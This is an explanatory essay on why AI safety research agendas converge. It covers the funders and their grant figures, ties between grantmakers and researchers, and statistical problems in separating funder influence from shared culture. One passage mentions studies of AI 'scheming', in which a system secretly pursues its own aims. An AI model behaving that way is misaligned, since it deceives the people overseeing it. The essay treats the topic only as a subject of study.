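# Funder influence or shared culture: what explains why AI safety research agendas converge

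## Who pays for AI safety research and how funders and researchers are connected

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems acting in line with human goals and prevent them from doing severe or irreversible harm. It includes technical research on the systems and work on the laws and institutions around them. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, distinguish it from AI ethics, whose researchers have concentrated on bias, transparency and the distribution of power, though they acknowledge that the two fields overlap. Much of the best-known AI safety work outside companies depends on charitable grants, as 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* points out. Many of the people who make those grants, and many who are funded by them, come from two communities.

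Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and quantitative reasoning to decide how money and careers can do the most good. A group of Oxford academics coined the name in 2011. Its early causes were mostly malaria nets and deworming, and the risk of extinction from AI is now one of its main concerns. The rationalist community, which is somewhat older, grew up around the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky and the online forum LessWrong. Its members discuss how to reason well, and from early on they also discussed what a machine more intelligent than people might do. The two communities share many members, especially in Berkeley, San Francisco and London.

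A research agenda is a set of problems that a group aims to solve, together with its methods and its reasons for thinking that solutions would help. In interpretability, researchers try to work out what a trained neural network is computing, and those in the branch called mechanistic interpretability trace the computation to individual components. Other groups run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could, for example, break into computer systems or help someone build a biological weapon. In agent foundations, the most abstract of the three agendas, researchers prove theorems about idealised decision-makers, hoping that the results will hold for future systems that nobody can yet test.

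Agenda convergence happens when researchers in a field come to work on the same problems with the same methods, as when students, nonprofits and company teams all take up mechanistic interpretability with the same tools. A shared goal is not enough. Nearly everyone in AI safety wants to prevent a catastrophe, but the daily work of an agent-foundations theorist has little in common with that of someone who tests models for hacking skill.

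### The money in 2025 and 2026

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, itself a small grant platform, is the fullest public tally of what each funder gives. The table shows the bulletin's figures for seven funders as of 1 November 2026.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | Staff statements about planned grants |
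| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | Estimate; no list of AI safety recipients by November |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | Target in hiring material that Longview later took down |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | Stated ceiling for all its focus areas |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100M | Year-end goal; over $60M in hand by August |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | Mostly recommendations already made |
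| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | Estimate; no awards from its 2026 calls by November |

Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025, mainly distributes the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Longview advises wealthy donors and runs its own funds. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) began as a way to organise donations by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Macroscopic is a Swiss nonprofit. Astralis pools money from more than a dozen donors and accepts none from major AI companies or their employees. Schmidt Sciences spends the money of former Google head Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy, mostly on academic science. The OpenAI Foundation is the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI.

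The 2025 column adds up to $544 million, and Coefficient supplied three quarters of it. In July 2026, Coefficient announced a $160 million grant to an organisation called Resolution. That grant is larger than the combined 2025 funding from all the other funders in that column.

But these sums cover far more than research. Coefficient's $409 million combines two funds that also pay for policy work, training courses and events. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger put its technical AI safety grants at $157 million in 2025, more than three times the year before. That number is more useful for a question about technical research agendas, and it is well under half of the $409 million.

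The 2026 column mixes money already promised to named recipients with money that funders hope to give. Sources differ even on what Coefficient's $1 billion covers. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a post by Coefficient staff, describes about $1 billion in AI grants from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation alone, while a Coefficient job advertisement gives about the same sum for AI and biosecurity together. An earlier version of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* from the same year listed Longview at $350 million and SFF at $30 million. Those figures are now $200 million and $60 million.

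The gap between pledge and payment is widest at the OpenAI Foundation. It committed $25 billion to health research and what it calls AI resilience but set no timetable, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *OpenAI Awards $40.5 Million to a Wide Range of Nonprofits* (2025). The $40.5 million in the title went to general charities, so the table shows a zero. Much of the foundation's wealth is in shares, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*, and these must be converted to cash before they can fund grants.

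The table's rows also overlap. Some funders give to other funders, so Manifund's wider tally counts certain dollars twice. Coefficient, for instance, funds BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now makes its own grants. According to its *Grantmaking* page, the research nonprofit FAR.AI similarly runs a programme with $12 million from Open Philanthropy and considers only researchers nominated by established experts. This double counting hardly changes the totals, but it matters more to anyone treating the funders as independent. Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a second donor to SFF's main 2026 round and gave $29 million of the $63 million. The person behind the table's largest row therefore also paid for nearly half of a smaller one, though a different panel judged the applications. People also move between funders. The director of Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme left for the OpenAI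 Foundation in July 2026, and the programme's advisory board includes Ajeya Cotra, who worked on AI strategy at Coefficient until 2025.

A single research group may also draw on most of the funding sources in the table at once. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* lists Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and SFF among the group's backers in 2025, along with a fund that the AI companies' industry body supports. Nobody could attribute FAR.AI's agenda to one donor from its accounts alone.

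Companies and governments also fund a great deal of safety research. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind pay for their own safety teams, whose salaries and computing costs do not appear in the table. The UK AI Security Institute runs a pooled fund of more than £27 million for alignment research, with Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft among the contributors. In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation have a joint programme, AI Forge, that offers universities about $1.5 million per award for work on interpretability, control and robustness. Philanthropists fund those topics too, so anyone who explains convergence by looking only at charitable donors also has to explain why a defence agency's list resembles theirs.

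### How the community and its donors grew up together

According to Campos and Schiff, the sector's distinctive culture and a small set of donors shaped each other over some twenty years. Yudkowsky founned what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000, at first to speed up the building of human-level AI. By 2005 its staff had decided that such a system might kill everyone, and they began working to prevent that. A few private donors, led by the investor Peter Thiel, kept the institute going. Yudkowsky introduced Thiel to Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, and Thiel became the first investor in their company, DeepMind. So the connections between safety researchers, donors and AI companies are older than any of the large foundations in the table.

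Most of the early influential texts came from MIRI and from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom led. Researchers still use terms from that period, such as "alignment" and "corrigibility" (roughly, a system's tendency to let people correct it or shut it down). During the same years, the readers of LessWrong became the rationalist community, effective altruism developed alongside it, and the two began to mix.

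Campos and Schiff place the turning point in 2015 and 2016, when Elon Musk gave $10 million to the new Future of Life Institute, OpenAI opened, and leadership of the field passed from MIRI's circle to people closer to effective altruism. The newcomers thought the technical problem was less hopeless than MIRI did. They also expected AI to improve gradually, which made it sensible to learn from experiments on present-day systems. Campos and Schiff associate this outlook with the researchers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano and with Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy. The two researchers and the funder held it at about the same time. Open Philanthropy then became the sector's main grantmaker, with $330 million in grants by 2023 that paid for students, conferences, fellowships and new organisations.

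This is a narrative history drawn largely from published writings and press reports, and Campos and Schiff call for interviews and archival work to test it. Still, it establishes that researchers had not settled their priorities before donors arrived.

### Documented ties

The most systematic evidence on the people who choose the grants is a census from mid-2025. Its compiler directed a Washington advocacy group that several of the funders had turned down. The census used staff biographies and LinkedIn profiles from five funders: Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic, SFF and the Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller fund that has since closed. Fifteen people had a background mainly in "academic-style" research, meaning they had spent their time reading and writing long, abstract documents, at a university or elsewhere. One had clear professional experience in political advocacy, five were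 doubtful cases, and ten had done an internship or a side project in politics. After giving partial credit for the doubtful and minor cases, the compiler counted the equivalent of 19 researchers and 5 advocates, a ratio of nearly four to one.

A second check of the profiles showed nobody on an AI safety team who had made grants at a foundation outside effective altruism. The typical grantmaker had done safety research for a couple of years, then worked at a small effective altruist organisation before becoming a grantmaker.

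The census's compiler was arguing that funders undervalue advocacy, and some choices favor that argument. Recent graduates count as researchers, and the weights for partial experience are arbitrary. The census omits SFF's anonymous evaluators. Where the profiles allowed it, it also focused on staff who handle AI governance grants, so it is weaker evidence about the people who choose technical projects. But the gap between fifteen and one does not depend on the weights. The people who chose the grants had mostly done the same kind of work as the applicants.

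For most of a decade, an even smaller group, only a handful of people, judged technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder of technical research. *New roles on my team*, a post by a grantmaker who took up the work in October 2022, describes who ran these grants before then. Daniel Dewey led the programme at first. It later became a team of three under Nick Beckstead, with part-time help from Asya Bergal. All three left in 2021, and for a while Karnofsky handled the larger grants himself and Bergal the smaller ones.

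Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes the ties around one organisation, METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models for dangerous capabilities. Its founder and several of its researchers came from the companies whose models it tests. It has also hired former staff of Coefficient, Longview and 80,000 Hours, a careers service with roots in effective altruism. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Christiano, had worked at OpenAI. He later took charge of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and he is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient. Transformer is a news outlet whose own main funder is Coefficient, as the article discloses. These ties mean that a researcher at METR could pick up Coefficient's view of the field from colleagues and friends without ever reading a grant letter, though they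 don't show that anybody told METR what to study.

The best-documented case dates from March 2017, when Open Philanthropy (2017) published its reasons for giving OpenAI, then a nonprofit, $30 million over three years. In a section on relationships, it disclosed that Amodei and Christiano, both OpenAI researchers at the time, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

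According to the page, OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with a larger proposal in which Karnofsky would join the board and, with one other director, oversee safety and governance. Open Philanthropy expected more of the benefit to come from this partnership than from the money, and planned to ask afterwards whether it had made "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities". Karnofsky intended to argue for more work on alignment. Open Philanthropy thus set out to change OpenAI's priorities, but the page also describes OpenAI's leaders as already sharing its values. An earlier disagreement over how widely to distribute AI had faded before the grant, as OpenAI published material closer to Open Philanthropy's view.

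On the same page, Open Philanthropy wrote that it was comfortable with its share of OpenAI's budget because OpenAI had other large sources of money, and that this was less true of its other grantees in the field.

Outsiders can no longer collect such cases from the same source. Open Philanthropy's *Relationship Disclosure Policy* states that the organisation generally stopped publishing relationships between staff and grantees in August 2017 and removed most of the old disclosures from its website, partly to protect the privacy of staff and grantees. Staff still had to report these relationships internally before a grant went through. As a result, the ties now on public record are those that journalists, critics and the funders themselves happened to mention, so they can't be used to estimate how common such ties are.

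Funders disclose some of these ties themselves. Berger notes in his letter that his wife joined MATS as a research manager in December 2025. MATS is a training programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors. Coefficient gave its forerunner a first grant of $250,000 in 2019, when it was a student side project. MATS reports that over 80 per cent of its alumni now work full-time in the field, and Berger says they make up a meaningful part of the safety staff at some of the biggest AI companies. Philanthropic grants can therefore affect company safety teams that receive no philanthropic money.

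Researchers sometimes award grants themselves. *Regranting in 2026* describes Manifund's scheme for giving individuals a budget to distribute, and records a $38,000 grant to the newsletter ChinaTalk from Joel Becker and Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic. Such grants are tiny compared with Coefficient's, but they slightly increase the overlap between funders and researchers.

### Three explanations for agreement

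People who have looked at these facts explain the agreement between funders and researchers in three ways.

Some attribute the convergence to funder influence, meaning the difference between the agendas that exist and those that would exist if the funder had other preferences or were absent. A funder can influence agendas by selection, choosing people who already hold the views it favours, whose projects then grow while others run out of money. It can also steer researchers, who may change their agendas because of a grant, the hope of one, or a call for proposals. Transformer quotes Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, as calling the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and attributing it to Anthropic's leadership and "associated grantmakers". According to the same article, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, who study language models, wryly argued in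 2024 that academics have reason to embrace the label because students need advisers and funders need recipients. Campos and Schiff make the broadest claim, that sustained funding let Open Philanthropy express its strategic preferences and ideology through many channels at once.

Others point to shared culture, meaning the beliefs, training, reading and friendships that funders and researchers share apart from any grants. On this account, researchers needed funding but would have chosen much the same problems whoever provided it. Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson described AI safety in 2023 as a "near-monoculture", and Campos and Schiff attribute that partly to the rationalists' influence on the field. Transformer likewise argues that when funders and researchers live, work and date within the same few neighbourhoods, groupthink can pass for truth and a few ideas can crowd out the rest. The article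 also cites researchers who worry about studies of "scheming", where an AI system secretly pursues its own aims. They observe that most of the papers reporting scheming come from a small, overlapping set of authors in one tight-knit community that expects human-level AI soon.

The remaining explanation is that funders and researchers drew similar conclusions from the same evidence as AI systems changed. Berger gives this account of Coefficient Giving's turn towards experimental work. He writes that in early 2025 more capable models were making such research more tractable, and the field was now short of money and people rather than useful approaches. Coefficient responded with a public call that named the research directions it wanted to pay for. Berger gives a similar account of his own views. He spent most of his years at the organisation on global health and doubted that the AI work was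 as important or as tractable as his colleagues believed. Each year he half expected progress to slow down, but measurements of what models could do kept rising. He credits those measurements with changing his mind, although he had also been around those colleagues for about a decade.

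## Why the same facts fit both explanations

Imagine a field of 100 researchers, 80 working on topic X and 20 on topic Y. A single funder supports 72 of those working on X and 8 of those working on Y.

| | Funded | Not funded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works on X | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Works on Y | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Nine in ten of the X researchers have a grant, compared with four in ten of the Y researchers. Either funder influence or a shared culture could have produced this difference.

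In one possible history, all 80 people would have chosen X whoever was paying. They and the funder's staff had read the same essays and had the same friends, and the staff picked most of their grantees from this existing group. In the other, only 50 people would have chosen X on their own. Another 30 preferred Y but switched because grants for X were easier to get. All 30 got grants, as did 42 of the original 50, for a total of 72 grantees.

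The table is the same for both histories. They differ in how many people would work on X if the funder left, which is 80 in the first history and 50 in the second, but nobody can look that number up. The funder's influence is the difference between that number and the actual 80, so it is zero in the first history and 30 researchers in the second.

Surveying more people wouldn't help, because a table of 100,000 researchers in the same proportions would still fit both histories. Manski (2006), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*, distinguishes identification problems from statistical ones. Statistical inference deals with the error that comes from a limited sample, while identification concerns what an investigator could conclude from an unlimited one. In an identification problem, two different causes would produce the same observations, so more data of the same kind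 cannot distinguish them.

Charles Manski, an economist, recommends starting from what the data show without any assumptions and then adding assumptions one by one. Without assumptions, the number who would work on X without the funder could be anything from 0 to 100. If the funder has no effect on people it does not fund, the 8 unfunded X researchers and the 12 unfunded Y researchers would stay where they are, and the number lies between 8 and 88. If the funder also never pushes anybody away from X, the 8 funded Y researchers would stay on Y too, and the range narrows to between 8 and 80. Both histories still fit this range. The first assumption, which narrows the range more, is also doubtful, since a researcher may take up X in the hope of a grant and never get one. Manski's "law of decreasing credibility" describes this trade-off, in which stronger assumptions give more precise but less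 credible conclusions.

### When like-minded people find each other

This problem extends beyond grants to any network of people who choose their own connections, as Shalizi and Thomas (2010) proved in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*. Homophily is the tendency of people who are already alike to form ties, and contagion is their word for direct influence along a tie. They begin with a question parents ask: if your friend jumped off a bridge, would you jump too? A boy might say yes because his friend's example inspires him, or because they met through a love of roller coasters and are both thrill-seekers who would jump anyway. Or they may both be standing on a bridge that is falling down. Holding the friend back would tend to keep the boy on the bridge only if there is influence between them.

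Their proof uses a causal diagram, in which an arrow runs from a cause to its effect. It carries over to research funding if the tie between two people is a grant. Each person has an outlook that nobody has measured, and priorities that anyone can see. With no influence of the grantmaker on the researcher at all, the arrows run as follows:

grantmaker's earlier priorities ← grantmaker's outlook → **grant** ← researcher's outlook → researcher's later priorities

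A grantmaker's priorities in one year predict a grantee's research priorities in the next, even if the grantmaker has no influence on the research. The grantmaker's outlook shapes its priorities, and the researcher's outlook helps determine what he or she works on next. Because grants tend to go to like-minded people, the two outlooks tend to be similar. Real influence would change how well the grantmaker's priorities predict the researcher's, but nobody knows how well they would do so without it, so nobody can say how much influence contributes.

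A grant is what statisticians call a collider, a variable with two causes, because it depends on both the grantmaker's preferences and the researcher's. Ogburn (2017), in *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data*, explains that looking only at people who share a tie creates an association between the causes of that tie. Suppose half of all grantmakers and half of all researchers prefer theory, the rest prefer experiments, and no grantmaker has ever met a researcher. If grants go only to researchers who share the grantmaker's preference, every funded pair will match. Any study of grantees and their funders includes only funded pairs.

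Shalizi and Thomas show that controlling for a researcher's work before the grant doesn't separate funder influence from shared outlook, because an unmeasured outlook continues to affect the work afterwards. Ogburn gives the example of two students, Pat and Lee, who become friends because recent injuries have stopped them both from running. Pat gains weight within months, and Lee gains it by the end of the year. To anyone who doesn't know about the injuries, Lee seems to have followed Pat. Similarly, a grantmaker who reads about AI all day may reach a conclusion in spring that a researcher with the same habits of thought reaches independently in autumn.

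Measuring more traits helps only if the list is complete. Shalizi and Thomas discuss a study of how an online service spread among users of a messaging network. The study used 46 characteristics to match users whose friends had adopted the service with users who had no such friends. The effect of any unmeasured trait that shaped both friendship and adoption would still have been counted as influence. Researchers can identify the effect of influence if they observe either every trait that shapes people's behaviour or every trait that shapes their ties. For AI safety, the second would mean recording every trait that makes a grantmaker trust a person.

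Researchers' priorities could also track funders' more closely than the reverse without the funders leading. Shalizi and Thomas simulated a network of 400 people who had no influence on each other. Each had a hidden trait, tended to know people with similar traits, and named one acquaintance as a friend, with a preference for people near the middle of the range. Behaviour depended on the trait alone. Yet the same direction had the larger estimated effect in about 77 per cent of 5,000 runs, where chance would give half. An investigator could easily have mistaken this asymmetry for evidence of influence.

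A second simulation in the same paper poses a problem for the shared-culture explanation. Everyone had a fixed social type and made an initial choice by coin flip. People of the same type were more likely to know each other, and at each step one person copied a neighbour. Type had no effect on anyone's choice, yet after some time it predicted choice well, and in the run that Shalizi and Thomas show, the association later reversed. So even if effective altruists are much more likely than other researchers to work on interpretability, that would not prove that anything in effective altruism favours it. Friends may have copied one another after a more or less accidental start, which could have been an early grant.

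There is good evidence that AI safety researchers cluster. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, analysed 6,442 papers on AI safety and AI ethics from twelve conference venues between 2020 and 2025. In their network of authors with at least two papers, 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between people from the same camp. They call this homophily, but the pattern could come from researchers seeking out similar colleagues, from co-authors converting each other, or from separate funding sources. Some of it also results from the method, because they classified authors by the keywords in their papers, so two people who write a paper together automatically become more alike on the measure.

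Later work found one way around the 2010 result. If similar people cluster, an analyst should be able to infer their hidden traits from who knows whom, then control for each person's position in the network. *Estimating Causal Peer Influence in Homophilous Social Networks by Inferring Latent Locations* (Shalizi and McFowland, 2016) proves that this method recovers the true influence in large networks. The proof requires that the network grew exactly according to one of two standard models, that the analyst knows which one, and that the ties stay fixed while the behaviour spreads. AI safety fails at least the last condition, because the field is young and has grown quickly, and funders pay for many of the fellowships and events where people meet.

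Um (2024), in *A Bayesian Approach to Estimate Causal Peer Influence*, found that ignoring hidden similarity can lead to underestimates of influence as well as overestimates. An investigator therefore can't treat the raw correlation as an upper limit on influence.

### The person and the mirror

Even an investigator who had measured everyone's outlook would still face what Manski, in a 1993 paper, named the reflection problem. Suppose someone who knows nothing about mirrors sees a person and their reflection move at almost the same moment. The reflection might be causing the person to move, the person might be causing the reflection to move, or both might be responding to something else. The observer needs to know some optics to tell which, because watching for longer won't settle it.

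The algebra behind this is short. Economists usually study group influence with a linear model like the one in *Empirical Challenges with Peers-of-Peers Instruments in the Linear-In-Means Model* (2026). Let *y* be the percentage of time that a researcher spends on topic X and *Y* the average of *y* in the researcher's group. Let *z* be the number of years the researcher has spent in the effective altruist community and *Z* the group's average. Then, leaving out random error,

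*y* = β*Y* + γ*z* + δ*Z*

Here β is the pull of what colleagues do, γ is the effect of the researcher's own background, and δ is the effect of being surrounded by people with a certain background, whatever they work on. Averaging both sides over the group gives *Y* = β*Y* + γ*Z* + δ*Z*, and therefore

*Y* = (γ + δ)*Z* / (1 − β)

The group's average behaviour is just its average background multiplied by a constant. It contains no information that *Z* did not already contain. Putting it back into the first equation leaves

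*y* = γ*z* + [(δ + βγ) / (1 − β)]*Z*

Data on researchers can reveal γ and the whole quantity in square brackets. They cannot reveal β and δ separately.

If an investigator finds that γ and the bracket are both 4, two explanations fit. Researchers may copy each other at half strength (β = 0.5) while the group's background has no direct effect (δ = 0), or they may not copy each other at all (β = 0) while the group's background does have a direct effect (δ = 4). For a researcher with five years in the community whose colleagues average ten, both explanations predict a group average of 80 per cent and an individual figure of 60 per cent.

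A funder has more influence in the version where researchers copy each other. Suppose a new grant programme directly raises the share of time every researcher spends on X by 10 percentage points. If researchers don't copy each other, the average rises by 10 points, but if they do, each also responds to the others' changes and the average rises by 20. A funder could therefore have twice the effect in one field as in another that looks identical in the data.

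In the working paper *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, Manski (1991) also argues that an investigator who doesn't already know whose behaviour people attend to cannot work it out from how they behave. A safety researcher in Berkeley might take cues from office colleagues, a funder's staff, or a few writers on LessWrong, and the investigator has to choose which group's behaviour to average before writing down the equation.

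Economists have tried to address the problem by mapping who knows whom. If Ann knows Bob and Bob knows Carol, but Ann and Carol have never met, then Carol's background can affect Ann only through Bob, so it can be used to measure Bob's effect on Ann. *Empirical Challenges with Peers-of-Peers Instruments in the Linear-In-Means Model* warns that such measures are "not a panacea", since they may vary too little to be useful. *Weak Identification in Peer Effects Estimation* (2025) describes a related problem in dense networks, where the average across each person's acquaintances is nearly the same. These methods are unlikely to work well in a small community where most people are friends of friends. *Peer effect analysis with latent processes* (2025) finds that knowing the order in which people acted helps separate influence from shared circumstances, though its strongest results need a large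 network and a lot of data.

### Why holding culture constant does not work

One way to test whether shared culture explains the agreement is to compare funded and unfunded researchers who are equally immersed in it. This works if culture is only a confounder, a common cause of two things that makes them look causally linked. People from a certain background would then tend both to get grants and to choose topic X, and the comparison would remove the false link between the two. But culture may also be a mediator, a step through which funding has its effect. For example, a funder might pay for a course or a forum where people pick up a view of AI that leads them to X.

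Let *F* be the funding that a researcher has received, *C* a score for how far he or she shares the community's outlook, and *A* a score for how closely the researcher's agenda matches the funder's priorities. Suppose that

*A* = *eC* + *fF*

and that culture depends partly on earlier funding:

*C* = *bF* + *U*

where *U* is whatever outlook people would have had without the funder. One more unit of funding raises *A* by *f* directly. It also raises *C* by *b*, which raises *A* by *e* times *b*. The full effect is *f* + *eb*. An analyst who holds *C* fixed sees only *f*, because the comparison forbids culture to move, and has thrown away the path through *b*.

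If *f* = 0.2, *e* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.5, a unit of funding has a direct effect of 0.2 and an effect through culture of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, for a total of 0.5. An analyst who controls for culture reports only the 0.2. That estimate omits more than half of the funder's influence, which the analyst would probably credit to shared culture.

Leaving culture out of the analysis also gives a wrong estimate. Suppose the funder also favours people who already share its outlook, so that *U* is 0.4 higher for each unit of funding. The data then show culture rising by 0.9 per unit of funding, with 0.5 caused by the money and 0.4 by the funder's choice of people. A simple comparison of funded and unfunded researchers gives 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.74, which is too high.

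The true figure of 0.5 lies between the two estimates, but we can't tell where from the data, which show only that culture rises by 0.9 with funding. The funder's effect would be 0.2 if that rise came entirely from the funder choosing like-minded people, and 0.74 if it came entirely from the money. Every regression on these three variables would give the same results in either case.

Even the 0.2 estimate of funding's direct effect is unbiased only if nothing else affects both culture and agenda. Suppose a taste for mathematics draws people into the community and also towards X. Culture is then a collider, because both funding and that taste affect it. Among researchers equally immersed in the culture, those who had no funding probably had more of the taste. It would lead them to work on X anyway, so the direct effect of funding would look smaller than it is.

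Epidemiologists often face this problem, which *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* calls the confounder-mediator dilemma. In its example, obesity affects how much people exercise and exercise affects weight, so a survey that measures both on the same day cannot show which came first. The tutorial mentions a recommendation to report results both with and without the adjustment, which here would mean publishing both 0.2 and 0.74. *Principles of confounder selection* advises against adjusting for anything that may lie on the path from cause to outcome when the aim is to find the total effect, and suggests repeated measurements to help work out which came first.

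When researchers' outlooks and funding are measured repeatedly, the same problem arises that *Understanding Marginal Structural Models for Time-Varying Exposures* describes for drugs that patients start and stop. A person starts with some outlook and may get a first grant. A few years later their outlook has changed somewhat, they may get a second grant, and they end up with an agenda. The later outlook is a mediator for the first grant and a confounder for the second, so holding it fixed can hide part of the first grant's effect, while ignoring it can bias the estimate of the second's. Statistical methods can handle such sequences, but they need dated records of people's outlooks before each grant, including those of people who never got one.

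### How a funder can change a field without changing a mind

So far, influence has meant that a funder changes researchers' views or topics. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) describes how a funder can transform a field without changing any researcher's beliefs.

One historical case involves a class of heart drugs. Irregular heartbeats precede most heart attacks, and in the late 1970s cardiologists disagreed about whether suppressing them with drugs would save lives. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard was cautious and judged the drugs by whether patients died. Joel Morganroth and Roger Winkle judged them by whether the heartbeat became regular, which took days instead of years to show. Drug companies funded the researchers who used the quicker measure. When Winkle later found signs of deadly side effects, the companies cancelled his contracts. Morganroth's views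 did not change when he began working with industry, but he could now publish a great deal, and he became influential. His measure became the standard, even among researchers with no company money. A large trial in 1989 then showed that the drugs increased deaths.

Holman and Bruner simulated this with 20 researchers choosing between two treatments. Treatment A succeeds 50 per cent of the time and treatment B, the drug, 45 per cent. In each round, researchers test the treatment they think is better and rationally update their beliefs on their own results and those of their contacts. Their methods differ, and some make B look better than it is. A company picks researchers whose methods favour B by more than a set margin and pays for extra trials. Occasionally a researcher leaves, and the replacement learns a method from an existing researcher, most likely one who runs many trials.

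That last step accounts for much of the company's effect. Suppose each of the 20 researchers runs 75 trials a round, and the company pays for another 100 from each of five of them. Those five now run 875 of the field's 2,000 trials. They are a quarter of the researchers, but about 44 per cent of newcomers will learn their methods, and some of those newcomers will qualify for company money in turn. In the simulations, even modest funding made the field significantly less likely to settle on the better treatment. The company had no effect when all the researchers used the same method, because it then had no differences in method to select from.

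An independent funder made things worse if it rewarded productivity, because company money had made the researchers the company favoured more productive. The funder helped if it ignored company-funded trials. A similar problem could arise in AI safety when one grantmaker relies on track records that another funded, or on nominations from established experts.

Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, object that no real company knows in advance whose methods will suit it. They simulated 100 scientists and a funder that had to learn by trial and error whom to support. The funder could still turn the field away from the correct answer, and more easily when the scientists' methods were more diverse. Adding a second funder that chose scientists at random made it harder for the first to mislead the field.

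Neither model uses data from AI safety, and both assume a funder that profits from a false conclusion. AI safety's philanthropic funders have no product to sell, and nobody knows yet which agendas are right. But the mechanism requires only a funder with a preference and a field with some initial disagreement. AI safety had such a disagreement around 2015, between MIRI's circle and the researchers who favoured experiments.

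Suppose that, of the hundred researchers, all 80 who work on X chose it freely, but half of all grantees would have left for other jobs without a grant. Without the funder, the field would lose 36 people on X and 4 on Y. That would leave 60 researchers, 44 of them on X, and X's share would fall from 80 per cent to 73. Yet all 80 could truthfully say that the money had no effect on their opinions. So finding researchers who held a view before their first grant is evidence against steering, but not against selection.

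### Common evidence and common tools

Some agreement may arise because funders and researchers respond to the same outside events, rather than because of the funder or the culture. Ogburn calls this confounding by shared environment. In her example, two students gain weight, one sooner than the other, after their local gym and grocery shop close and are replaced by fast food. She notes that people with social ties also tend to follow the same information and work in the same industry. When a new model shows an alarming ability, grantmakers and researchers read about it in the same week. Tools can have a similar effect. If new software makes a certain experiment cheap, students will run it and funders will see that a small grant now pays for more research.

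Common evidence is a third possible explanation for the table in the example of the hundred researchers. The 80 may have chosen X because it had become the most workable problem. In that case, they would keep working on X if the funder left, just as they would if shared culture had led them to it, so removing the funder cannot distinguish common evidence from shared culture. Looking at people outside the community who see the same evidence is a better test, and DARPA's choice of similar topics is some reason to take common evidence seriously.

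Still, this cause is hard to separate from the others. A funder may have paid for the software. Researchers also react differently to the same evidence, so a test result that alarms someone who already expects human-level AI soon may not worry someone else. Ogburn makes the same point about her students, who may be friends because they live in the same neighbourhood or may live there because they are friends.

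### What would tell them apart

The explanations predict different outcomes when one cause changes and the others stay roughly constant. The table below lists these predictions, with funder influence split into steering and selection. Each prediction assumes that only one explanation is at work and that people have had time to finish what they had already started.

If an agenda persists after its funder leaves, that is weaker evidence for culture than it looks, because an outlook that researchers learned on a course the funder paid for can outlast the funding. An investigator also learns little from a change of evaluators if the new ones are friends of the old ones. In the table, the new evaluators and the new funder therefore come from outside the community and have different tastes. The researcher who leaves the community keeps his or her grant, since otherwise funding and culture would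 change at once.

| Event | Steering | Selection | Shared culture | Common evidence and tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funding stops | Former grantees move to other topics | Former grantees keep their views, but many leave the field and X shrinks | Researchers look for other money to do the same work; X keeps its share | Same as for shared culture |
| Outside evaluators take over | Applicants change their proposals, then their research | Different people win; few individuals change topic | Different proposals win, but community members still prefer X | The new evaluators mostly choose X too |
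| A researcher leaves the community but keeps the grant | Stays on X while the grant lasts | Stays on X | Drifts away from X as friends and reading change | Stays on X until the evidence or tools change |
| A new funder with different tastes arrives | Some researchers switch to what it pays for | People who already held its views become more numerous and productive | Most community members stay on X, even if other work now pays better | The new funder moves towards X as it studies the evidence |

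## Other fields where money and shared culture were pulled apart

Economists and historians have studied who shaped research in some other fields by looking at well-documented cases where funders or leading scientists arrived or left. Two studies concern American medical research, where academics get most of their grant money from one public funder, the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Two older cases concern private foundations between the world wars, and historians have debated these cases using the foundations' own papers.

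### When a leading scientist dies

The physicist Max Planck remarked that new scientific truths win because their opponents die and a new generation grows up used to them. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested a version of this on 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. They came from a pool of 12,935 elite scientists, who made up about 5 per cent of the workforce. The 452 died at an average age of 61, about half after a long illness and 41 per cent suddenly.

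Such a death is a natural experiment, an event outside the researchers' control that changes one possible cause and leaves the others roughly unchanged. The star's influence ends in a particular year, for reasons unrelated to how promising the field is. The NIH continues its funding, and everyone else keeps the same training and friends.

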